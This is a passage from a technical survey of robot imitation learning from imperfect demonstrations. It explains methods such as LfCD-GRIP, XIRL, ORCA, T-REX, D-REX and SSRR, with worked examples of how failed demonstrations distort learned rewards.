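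Their method, LfCD-GRIP, builds on an earlier reward called *goal proximity*. A network $f$ learns to estimate how close a state is to the finished task. In a demonstration of $T$ steps, the target for the state at step $t$ is $\delta^{T-t}$. With $\delta = 0.95$, the final state has a target of 1 and the state 20 steps before it has a target of 0.36. States from the robot's own practice have a target of 0, which gives the loss

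$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[(f(s_t) - \delta^{T-t})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}\big[f(s_t)^2\big]$$

The robot's reward for each step is the change in proximity, $f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$. These changes add up to the final proximity minus the initial one, so every route to the goal earns the same undiscounted total. Discounting makes faster routes worth more. The reward formula doesn't include the robot's commands, so it doesn't penalise the robot for moving along several axes at once.

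The second half of the loss causes a problem when the robot can do more than the demonstrator. If the robot tries a shortcut that the demonstrator couldn't take, the states along it count as far from the goal, so the robot learns to return to the demonstrated route. Li and colleagues address this in two steps.

They first estimate which proximity values are reliable. They run the network several times on the same state, each time switching off a random selection of its units, and measure how much the outputs vary. A state from practice counts as reliable if its variance is lower than the highest variance among the demonstrated states.

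The second step fills in the gaps. When the robot passes through two reliable states in one run, the method spaces the states between them evenly by distance from the goal:

$$d_t = \left(1 - \frac{t}{k}\right) d_0 + \frac{t}{k}\, d_k$$

Here $d_0$ and $d_k$ are the estimated distances from the two reliable states to the goal, in demonstrator steps, and $k$ is the number of steps the robot took between them. The state at step $t$ then gets a target proximity of $\delta^{d_t}$. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it five steps later, at a point 10 steps from the goal. The four states in between get distances of 26, 22, 18 and 14. With $\delta = 0.95$, proximity rises from 0.21 to 0.60 in the robot's 5 steps, an increase that took the demonstrator 20 steps.

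Early in training, the method sets most of these filled-in values to zero, then gradually phases them in. Without this precaution, the robot relied on poor early estimates and failed to learn a simulated picking task.

Li and colleagues compared LfCD-GRIP with behaviour cloning, two adversarial imitation methods (GAIL, which uses the demonstrator's actions, and GAIfO, which doesn't), and SSRR, which learns from demonstrations made worse by added noise. They also tested plain goal proximity, with and without randomly switching off units.

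In a grid world, the single demonstration used only horizontal and vertical moves and took 32 steps, but the learner could also move diagonally. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, close to the best possible 24, while every other method averaged more than 32. In a continuous maze, the demonstrator's acceleration was limited to a tenth of the full range, and demonstrations averaged 264 steps. LfCD-GRIP took about 103 steps and plain goal proximity, an older idea, took 113, so most of the improvement there came from goal proximity. Penalising every step, a simpler way to encourage speed, didn't close the gap. LfCD-GRIP also had the shortest runs in simulated tasks where an arm had to pick up or push an object after learning from restricted demonstrations. Failed attempts count as the maximum length, so the averages reflect both speed and reliability. In the maze, LfCD-GRIP succeeded every time,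 compared with 69 per cent for GAIL and 12 per cent for behaviour cloning.

People recorded 550 demonstrations in a simulator for the test on a real arm, a WidowX 250s. The task was to grasp and lift a cube, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. Only behaviour cloning and LfCD-GRIP learned the task in simulation. On the real arm, the cloned policy took 100 seconds and LfCD-GRIP took 12, about eight times as fast (Li and colleagues describe it as ten times). The cube started in one of three fixed positions, and the policy received its location directly instead of through a camera.

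The method is sensitive to how long the proximity network is pretrained. In the grid world, pretraining for ten rounds instead of two raised the average from 25.2 to 33.5 steps, worse than the demonstration. The reward also still depends partly on the old controls, because proximity is measured in the demonstrator's steps. A stretch that was slow with the joystick counts as long even if the robot can cross it quickly.

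The change of body here is mild, because the demonstrator and the learner use the same arm and the learner can do everything the demonstrator could. Li and colleagues also assume that the task has a clear goal state and that demonstrators are competent and reach it. The method cannot detect a demonstration that misses the goal, because it gives the last state of every demonstration a proximity of 1 and sets the reliability threshold so that every demonstrated state passes. If a recording ended with the pens beside the glass, the method would label that scene as the finished task, treat the label as reliable and raise the value of the states that lead to it.

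## How XIRL aligns videos across bodies, and which steps require success

XIRL, the reward-learning method that Zakka and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats the last frame of every video as a picture of the finished task. It also assumes that all the videos pass through corresponding stages. Mattson and colleagues point out that both assumptions can fail when some demonstrators don't finish the task. XIRL doesn't need labels for which body appears in a video, what commands the body received or which frames show the same stage of the task.

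### Matching frames there and back

An *encoder* is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's *embedding*. XIRL's encoder starts as a ResNet-18, a standard network already trained to classify photographs. For the sweeping task, it outputs 32 numbers per frame. Further training on the videos should make embeddings similar for frames at the same stage of the task, even when the frames show different bodies.

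The training objective is *temporal cycle-consistency* (TCC), which Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues developed on videos of people pouring drinks and doing sports (*Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, 2019). The program takes a frame from one video and finds the frame in a second video with the most similar embedding. It then finds the frame in the first video that is most similar to that match. If this is the starting frame, the match is cycle-consistent.

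Choosing a single nearest frame is all or nothing, so a small change to the encoder usually has no effect on the result and training has nothing to work with. TCC therefore uses a weighted average of frames. Suppose the first video has embeddings $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and the second has $b_1, \ldots, b_m$. The *soft nearest neighbour* of frame $t$ is

$$\tilde{b} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha_k b_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert a_t - b_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\lVert a_t - b_l\rVert^2}}$$

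Nearby frames dominate this average. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, a frame at distance 0 has a weight of 1 and a frame at distance 2 has a weight of about 0.02. The same calculation leads back to the first video, where it gives an average frame number $\mu_t$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde{b} - a_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\lVert \tilde{b} - a_l\rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \beta_k\, k, \qquad L_t = (\mu_t - t)^2$$

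The loss $L_t$ is the squared distance, in frames, between the start and end of the round trip. At each training step, XIRL picks four videos at random, takes 40 frames from each and adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss between pairs of videos. Training took about half an hour on a desktop computer.

The loss is low only if frames from different times have different embeddings and these embeddings change in a corresponding way across videos. An encoder can achieve this by tracking progress through the task. But nothing in the loss refers to the task, so if every video had a progress bar along its edge, the encoder could get an equally low loss by tracking the bar.

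Dwibedi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the stage of an action from TCC embeddings. For golf swings and tennis serves, it needed only one labelled video to match ordinary supervised training on about 50. They also measured alignment by *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if every pair of frames in one video has matches in the same order in another, and −1 if every pair is reversed. On the pouring videos, training with the squared-error loss above gave a tau of 0.61, while a version that also penalised uncertain matches gave 0.85. XIRL uses the squared-error version, so its alignment may have had room to improve even with perfect demonstrations.

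### From embeddings to a reward

After training, XIRL freezes the encoder $\phi$ and computes a *goal embedding*, the point that stands for the finished task. It is the average embedding of the last frame of all $N$ videos:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(v_i^{L_i})$$

where $v_i^{L_i}$ is the last frame of video $i$. The reward for a state $s$ is the negative squared distance between its image and the goal:

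$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2$$

The constant $\kappa$, the average distance from the videos' first frames to the goal, keeps rewards on a manageable scale. The reward is zero at the goal and negative everywhere else. Since the reward doesn't depend on the robot's actions, a new robot can use it with its own set of actions.

The robot then practises with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This last step does not directly require successful demonstrations, but it relies on an encoder trained only on them. Zakka and colleagues note that the encoder has to generalise to new states during practice because the demonstrations "only contain successful trajectories".

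### What the 2021 tests found

Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL with several other image-based rewards. One used the ResNet-18 without further training, and another used a classifier trained to recognise the last frames of demonstrations. A third, the time-contrastive network, learned to give frames from nearby moments of the same video similar embeddings. A fourth paired frames from different bodies by time, as if every body worked at the same pace.

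In the first test, the demonstrations came from the same body as the learner, which learned the sweeping task in fewer practice steps with XIRL's reward than with the alternatives. The main test held out each of the four bodies in turn, trained the encoder on videos of the other three, and then used the resulting reward to train the held-out body. XIRL's reward again did better than the other learned rewards. In both tests, it was at least as efficient as the true reward.

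The third test used videos of people pushing an object to teach a simulated Sawyer robot arm to push a puck. An earlier method for this task, Reinforcement Learning from Videos, needed people to mark which human and robot frames corresponded. A policy trained with XIRL's reward, which didn't need those labels, learned faster than both the earlier method and a policy trained on the simulator's sparse reward. But Zakka and colleagues took the earlier method's results from its original paper, which used a different implementation of soft actor-critic, so the reward may not account for the whole difference between the two methods. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

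*Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) took that step a year later. Its method, GraphIRL, first converts each video into a graph of the objects and their interactions, which removes distractions such as texture, and then matches the graphs over time. GraphIRL handled varied videos better than earlier methods, and it outperformed a hand-designed reward in a pushing task on a real robot.

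### How alignment can invent progress

An invented example shows what can happen when TCC compares a successful video with a failed one. Each embedding is a single number that correctly measures progress. The successful video has embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3, and the failed one, which stalls after the first stage, has 0, 1, 1, 1. For simplicity, we use exact nearest neighbours, average any ties and number the frames from 0 to 3.

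When the cycle starts from the successful video, frames 0 and 1 return to themselves. Frames 2 and 3 have no counterpart in the stalled video, so they match its frames at 1 and return to frame 1, with squared errors of 1 and 4. When the cycle starts from the stalled video, frame 0 returns to itself, and the other three frames all match frame 1 of the successful video. That frame matches stalled frames 1, 2 and 3 equally well, so each of the three returns to their average position, 2, with squared errors of 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors in both directions total 7.

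| Successful video | Stalled video | What the embeddings imply | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nothing ever changes | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | The truth | 7 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Both videos stall | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Both videos succeed | 0 |

The loss is lowest for the last row, where the stalled robot appears to finish the task. The true embedding has a higher loss than even one that hides the progress in the successful video. Soft matching gives nearly the same totals if the embeddings are far enough apart.

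An encoder can't always reach the last row. XIRL scores each image separately, so identical images always have identical embeddings, and a robot that stood still would appear to make no progress. But a robot that wandered around without moving any blocks would produce images that the encoder could tell apart. Other videos also limit the damage, because if successful runs often show the robot in the same places early in the task, giving those images late-stage embeddings would raise the loss elsewhere. The illustration therefore shows which way a failed video pushes the encoder, but not how far the encoder will move.

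The same push helps when two successful demonstrators have different bodies. A gripper that fetches blocks one at a time passes through a stage with one block in the zone. A long stick may skip that stage by sweeping all three blocks in together. The loss encourages the encoder to match the gripper's one-block frames to some part of the stick's sweep, and the middle is a sensible match. But the loss is the same whether a stage is missing because the body didn't need it or because the demonstrator never got that far.

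A newer form of TCC can leave frames unmatched. Liu and Song use it to align human and robot videos, with an additional network output that estimates a weight $b$ between 0 and 1 for each frame. A frame with cycle error $\ell$ then contributes

$$b\,\ell + (1-b)\,\frac{1}{\ell}$$

to the loss. A frame that has a counterpart can reach a low loss with $b$ near 1 and a small error, and a frame without one can do so with $b$ near 0 and a large error. If $\ell$ is the squared error in the illustration and every weight takes its best value, the true embedding's loss falls from 7 to 3.25. That is still more than 0, but the pressure to invent progress would be weaker in longer videos, where a frame that misses its starting point by 20 frames adds only 1/400. Liu and Song introduced the weight to handle irrelevant parts of human recordings, which is an easier problem than a dataset full of failures.

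Liu and Song's results also show that matching frames between people and robots can be imprecise. They combined this form of TCC with a method that corrects for differences in speed. Depending on the task and setting, 58 to 72 per cent of the matched human and robot frames belonged to the same phase. With general-purpose image features from a network called DINOv3, only 22 to 49 per cent did. Liu and Song warn that their approach may struggle when people and robots use very different strategies or do things in a different order.

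### How failures move the goal

Failed videos also affect the goal embedding, even if the encoder measures progress perfectly. In another invented illustration, every successful video ends at 1 and every failed one ends at 0.4. If 60 per cent of the videos succeed, the goal embedding is

$$g = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$$

and the highest reward goes to an unfinished state. The table leaves out the scaling constant $\kappa$.

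| Videos that succeed | Goal embedding | Reward for the finished task | Reward where failures end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.360 |
| 90% | 0.94 | −0.004 | −0.292 |
| 60% | 0.76 | −0.058 | −0.130 |
| 50% | 0.70 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.130 | −0.058 |

The robot collects this reward at every step, so with a goal of 0.76 it does best by reaching a state near 0.76 and staying there. If a share $p$ of videos succeed and the two endpoints are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the finished task is $(1-p)\Delta$ from the goal embedding and the failures' endpoint is $p\Delta$ from it. So when fewer than half the videos succeed, the robot earns more reward by stopping where the failures stopped than by finishing the task, however close the failures came.

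Real embeddings have many dimensions, which can make the shift less harmful. Suppose the failures are split evenly between two endpoints that are equally far from the finished task but in perpendicular directions. The finished task then scores higher than either endpoint at any success rate above zero, because the two kinds of failure partly cancel out. The shift is most harmful when most demonstrators fail in the same way, for example by leaving the same block just outside the zone.

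An engineer can avoid this problem by averaging only images known to show the finished task, but this doesn't repair the alignment. If TCC has given the last frames of failed videos the same embedding as the last frames of successes, the goal embedding will look correct and a stalled robot will still earn the maximum reward. Mattson and colleagues supplied true goal images when they trained XIRL on mixed-quality videos, and the robot still failed to learn the task, so a misplaced goal can't have been the only cause.

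### What other video-matching rewards assume

Many other methods score a robot's attempt by comparing its frames directly with those of a demonstration. One common approach uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile of sand into another. Here the piles are the frames of the attempt and the frames of the demonstration. If $d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)$ is the distance between the embeddings of frame $t$ of the attempt and frame $j$ of the demonstration, the matching and the reward are

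$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t,j} \mu_{tj}\, d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j), \qquad r(o_t) = -\sum_j \mu^*_{tj}\, d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)$$

where $\mu_{tj}$ is the amount of frame $t$ assigned to frame $j$. In the standard form, the program must fully assign every frame on both sides.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a "bag of states", because it reflects which states appeared but not their order. An attempt that runs through the demonstration backwards would match it perfectly. Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching frames in order, from the first pair to the last, while letting several frames of one video match a single frame of the other. TemporalOT, the method in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024), keeps optimal transport but allows matches only between frames at nearby time steps,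 which works if the robot and the demonstrator keep roughly the same pace.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that time warping and TemporalOT can both reward a robot that never finishes the task. Time warping lets any number of the robot's frames match the same stage, so the robot can wait at an intermediate stage for most of the attempt and still be rewarded. With TemporalOT, a slow robot that never reaches the later stages can outscore an efficient one if the demonstration runs at an uneven pace.

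Their own reward, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), treats each demonstration frame as a subgoal and estimates whether the robot has reached all of them in order:

$$P_{tj} = e^{-\lambda d(o_t, \tilde{o}_j)}, \qquad C_{tj} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}P_{tj}\}, \qquad r_t = C_{t,n-1}P_{tn}$$

Here $P_{tj}$ measures how close the robot is to subgoal $j$ at time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly that value falls with distance. The *coverage* $C_{tj}$ measures how well the robot has reached the first $j$ subgoals in order by time $t$. Because of the maximum, the robot keeps credit for earlier subgoals after it moves on. To earn the full reward at time $t$, the robot must have covered the first $n-1$ subgoals and be at the last one.

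This table compares these rewards using the earlier illustration. Distances are differences between the one-number embeddings, and $\lambda = 1$. Lower costs and higher ORCA rewards are better.

| Demonstration | Robot's attempt | Transport cost | Time-warping cost | ORCA reward at the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (0, 1, 2, 3) | Finishes (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Success (0, 1, 2, 3) | Runs backwards (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |
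| Success (0, 1, 2, 3) | Stalls (0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Stalled (0, 1, 1, 1) | Finishes (0, 1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Stalled (0, 1, 1, 1) | Stalls (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the demonstration succeeds, ORCA gives low scores to both bad attempts. When the demonstration stalls, all three methods score another stalled attempt above one that finishes the task. Keeping the stages in the right order doesn't help if the demonstration leaves some of them out.

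Zhu and colleagues describe versions of optimal transport that tolerate poor demonstrations. *Partial* transport matches only a chosen share of the frames, and *unbalanced* transport adds a penalty for leaving frames unmatched. Partial transport stops penalising a robot for finishing when the demonstrator didn't. But in the illustration, if the program matches only half the frames, there is also no penalty for stalling when the demonstration succeeds, because the program leaves out the frames that are hardest to match, which show the task being completed.

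Directly comparing frames from robots with different bodies may make little sense. The survey suggests the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within each robot's data. This removes the need for a shared measure of distance but doesn't determine which demonstrations are worth matching.

### How well ORCA works

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They gave each robot a single demonstration, in which the first fifth ran at its original speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. The scores below are averages, given as a fraction of the expert's return.

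| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORCA, after initial training with TemporalOT | 0.50 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 |
| Counting subgoals reached within a fixed distance | 0.16 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |

Huey and colleagues describe this as a 4.5-fold improvement over TemporalOT. The improvement over counting subgoals is about threefold. The average combines task scores ranging from 1.25 for pushing a bottle with a stick to 0.04 or less on three tasks. When the demonstrations kept their normal pace, ORCA scored 0.57 with the initial training and 0.33 without it. Without that training, a robot in the stick task pushed the bottle directly, because being near the stick earned enough partial credit for the earlier subgoals.

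ORCA lost more performance when Huey and colleagues added pauses to a demonstration than when they sped parts of it up. This result is more worrying for demonstrations of uneven quality, because human operators are usually too slow rather than too fast. ORCA also requires that the new robot be able to achieve every subgoal. A gripper that can't scoop up several pens at once would fail at a subgoal taken from a video of a human hand doing so. Huey and colleagues leave transfer between bodies to future work.

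ORCA can still help sort good attempts from bad ones if it can compare them with trustworthy demonstrations. Luu, Ton and colleagues started with robot policies that succeeded about 40 per cent of the time and recorded 500 attempts by each (*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, 2026). They scored short segments of these attempts against a few demonstrations, then trained the policy to favour the higher-scoring segments. Averaged over five robomimic tasks, the success rate was 46.7 per cent with ORCA's raw scores, 61.7 per cent with time warping and 74.5 per cent with the increase in ORCA's score over each segment. The raw scores did badly because they measure cumulative progress, so a segment near the end of a good attempt scores highly even if nothing happens in it.

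For four of the five tasks, the reference demonstrations that Luu and colleagues call expert come from robomimic's six operators, whose skill varied. This suggests that the method can work with references of varying skill, at least when the program scores each segment against several of them and keeps the best result. However, the policies and demonstrations all involved the same kind of robot, and the scoring assumes that a robot moves fairly steadily towards its goal.

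### Experts with "varying skill levels"

Zakka and colleagues conclude that XIRL scales well to many bodies or to "experts with varying skill levels". Their data support this if skill means speed. Even for a single body, demonstration lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.5 steps for the long stick and 35 for the short stick. Some of this variation came from the random starting positions of the blocks, but XIRL worked with successful runs of very different lengths.

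TCC should also work better with a slow but successful demonstrator than with one who never finishes. If the video in the first illustration paused and then continued, with embeddings 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, its total error against the successful video would be 2 instead of 7. The loss would still train the encoder to represent some progress during the pause, but every stage would have a true counterpart in the other video.

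If skill includes whether the demonstrator finishes the task, the experiments provide no comparable support. Zakka and colleagues discarded the failed sweeping runs and did not test how many failures XIRL could tolerate in its training videos.

XIRL showed that an encoder trained on successful videos can give sensible rewards to some failed runs. The pen task was to move five pens to one cup and then to another. A hand that left the pens in the first cup earned about half the final reward of a complete run, and a mechanical grabber that dropped them outside the second cup also scored low. Dwibedi and colleagues had found something similar in a bench-press video, where the distance from a typical lift rose sharply once the person started doing something else. But if the failures had been in the training set, TCC would have pushed their embeddings towards those of the successes.

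XIRL can therefore do without labels only once the failed demonstrations have been removed. In the sweeping task, the simulator could do this automatically because it tracked the blocks' positions. With ordinary videos, a person or another program has to determine whether each demonstrator finished the task.

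## Using rankings and quality ratings instead of assuming optimality

People who can't steer a robot well can often tell which of two recordings shows the task done better. A *preference label* records that judgement. Methods that learn from preference labels assume that the judge is usually right, so the demonstrations don't have to be near-optimal. Researchers developed the main methods for a single robot body, and Mattson and colleagues later extended the approach to several bodies.

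### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of these methods rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The total reward of a recording $\tau$ is the sum over its states, $\hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau}\hat{r}(s)$. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers recording $B$ to recording $A$ as

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(B)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}}$$

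If $B$ has a total reward of 2 and $A$ has a total of 1, this is $7.39/(2.72 + 7.39) = 0.73$. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log P(B \succ A)$$

over all pairs in which the judge preferred $B$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge did prefer $B$. If the judge preferred $A$, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two totals towards the opposite order.

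This is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, except that a judge now chooses between whole recordings. A demonstrator's clumsy movements therefore no longer count as evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

Because the model adds up the rewards in each recording, differences in length can distort comparisons. Raising the reward of every state by 0.1 adds 10 to the total for a recording of 100 frames but only 5 for one of 50 frames. Comparing clips of equal length avoids this.

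### How poor demonstrations can point to better behaviour

Suppose no demonstrator in the sweeping task delivers more than one of the three blocks to the zone, and the reward is a weight $w$ times the number of blocks there. If the judge ranks the one-block runs above the runs that deliver none, $w$ must be positive. Delivering all three blocks then earns the highest reward, although no demonstrator did so.

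The ranking alone doesn't guarantee this result. A reward that rises with the first block and falls with the second fits the same labels, and only the assumption of a single weight rules it out. A neural network has no such restriction, so experiments are needed to test whether it extrapolates correctly.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best instead of assuming they are optimal. T-REX cuts the demonstrations into short clips, gives each clip the rank of its demonstration, and trains a network on pairs of clips with the Bradley-Terry loss. The network scores states, so T-REX doesn't need the demonstrators' actions.

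Brown and colleagues took demonstrations for three simulated walking robots from policies early in their training and ranked the demonstrations by true reward. They trained the reward function on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips, then trained a new policy on the learned reward plus a standard penalty for effort. The table gives the distance each robot travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Cloning from video | T-REX | Policy trained on true reward |
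|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Half-Cheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned from demonstrations in which it barely moved, yet it travelled almost as far as it did under a policy trained on the true reward. The four-legged Ant did worse than its best demonstrator when the demonstrations were better, and its learned reward also correlated less well with the true reward.

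T-REX also beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari video games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs, which makes the results look better than they would on average. In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored zero, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games without a decisive result. When trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in the other two, which involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

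### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for a learned reward to lead to better performance than the demonstrations. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with the absolute weights adding up to at most 1. The trained policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

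$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is the expected true reward, so the left side is how far the demonstrations $D$ fall short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference, for any feature, between the totals that the trained and optimal policies accumulate.

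Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy can earn at most 100. If the learned reward is always within 0.01 of the true reward and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero, the robot will beat any set of demonstrations that falls more than 2 points short of optimal. With errors of up to 0.1, the demonstrations must fall more than 20 points short. Worse demonstrations therefore make the condition easier to meet, provided they still lead to an accurate learned reward.

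An engineer can't check the condition in advance, because both terms on its right-hand side depend on the unknown true reward. A large error in one rarely visited state is also enough to violate it. Beating the demonstrators is also a weaker result than finding the right reward, and Kim and colleagues proved that a reward fitted to correct rankings can still be wrong.

Rankings reduce the number of candidate rewards. Any strict preference rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and a preference between two failures gives information that flawless demonstrations do not. Brown, Goo and Niekum estimate that each random comparison halves the set of remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove 99 per cent of the wrong rewards. This assumes that every preference is correct and that the comparisons are independent enough to remove different rewards. Comparisons among a few similar recordings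 would remove far fewer.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

Ranking twelve demonstrations can take up to 66 pairwise comparisons, and many existing datasets have no labels. D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), the method that Brown, Goo and Niekum built on their theory, generates its own ranking. It first clones a policy from the demonstrations. It then runs the cloned policy many times, replacing a growing share $\eta$ of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. T-REX then learns a reward function from the ranked runs.

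D-REX therefore assumes that the clone is better than random and gets worse as noise increases. If the clone picks the best action with probability $q$ and there are many possible actions, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps is roughly

$$T\,\big(1 - q(1-\eta)\big)$$

For $q = 0.6$ and $T = 100$, this gives 40 mistakes without added noise, 70 at $\eta = 0.5$ and 100 when every action is random. The formula assumes the clone is equally reliable in every state, and it counts all mistakes equally, regardless of how serious they are.

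Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, again reporting the best of three training runs. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 972.9, compared with 187.7 for the only demonstration and −115.9 for behavioral cloning. On Hopper, it scored 2,072.0 against 1,167.9 for the best demonstration, but the standard deviation between attempts was 1,574.2, and the adversarial method GAIL scored higher, at 2,700.2. D-REX fell short of the best demonstration only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14.0.

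Added noise is much more like random slips than like people's systematic errors. Suppose every demonstrator drops the pens just outside the glass. The clone does the same, and noise scatters the pens elsewhere, so the runs that leave the pens beside the glass rank highest. D-REX would then tend to reward the shared mistake. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that the damage done by noise also depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noisy runs may cover only a few of the ways a task can go wrong. They tried degrading runs systematically instead, and the resulting rewards tracked the true reward as well as or better than those from random noise.

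### Learning how fast noise does damage

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, proved that for three runs with increasing noise, the Bradley-Terry loss favours placing the middle run's total reward exactly halfway between the other two. This holds whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent. The proof assumes each total can take any value. A network that scores individual states has less freedom, since a run with 1 per cent noise looks almost the same as one with none.

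Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates how quickly performance falls. It starts with adversarial IRL, which produces a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

The four constants $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, steepness and position. Finally, SSRR trains a new reward so that the total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. Instead of assuming optimality, SSRR assumes that performance follows such a curve and that the rough reward is accurate enough to locate it. The first assumption held up well in ten simulated tasks, where such curves explained an average of 99.6 per cent of the variation. The second is less certain, because adversarial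 IRL itself assumes a good demonstrator.

| Robot | Average demonstration | Policy from D-REX | Policy from SSRR | Correlation with true reward: D-REX | Correlation with true reward: SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.970 |

For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the best of five learned rewards, which they chose using the true reward, so the policy scores are optimistic. Part of the improvement also comes from how SSRR generates its runs. It adds noise during adversarial IRL as well, which makes the rough reward more reliable on noisy runs. When D-REX used the same runs, its correlation rose to 0.880 on Hopper but fell to 0.199 on Ant.

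They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations, given by a person moving the arm by hand. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent using adversarial IRL alone. Its successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrator's.

### Ratings, confidence scores and labelled failures

A judge can also rate each recording separately, which takes 12 judgements for 12 recordings instead of the 66 needed to compare every pair. If the judge rates four recordings bad, four neutral and four good, the ratings order 48 of the 66 pairs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward function using only the order of such ratings, so nobody has to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral". On simulated robot tasks, with both human and simulated ratings,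 the method matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings or preferences.

*Confidence weighting* uses finer labels. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use scores for how likely individual steps are to have come from an optimal policy. Only a small portion of the steps needs a score. One of their two methods predicts the missing scores and then imitates each step in proportion to its score. These labels are harder to obtain than a ranking because a judge has to score individual steps. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no such scores when it compared methods of this kind, so it used each demonstrator's true reward instead.

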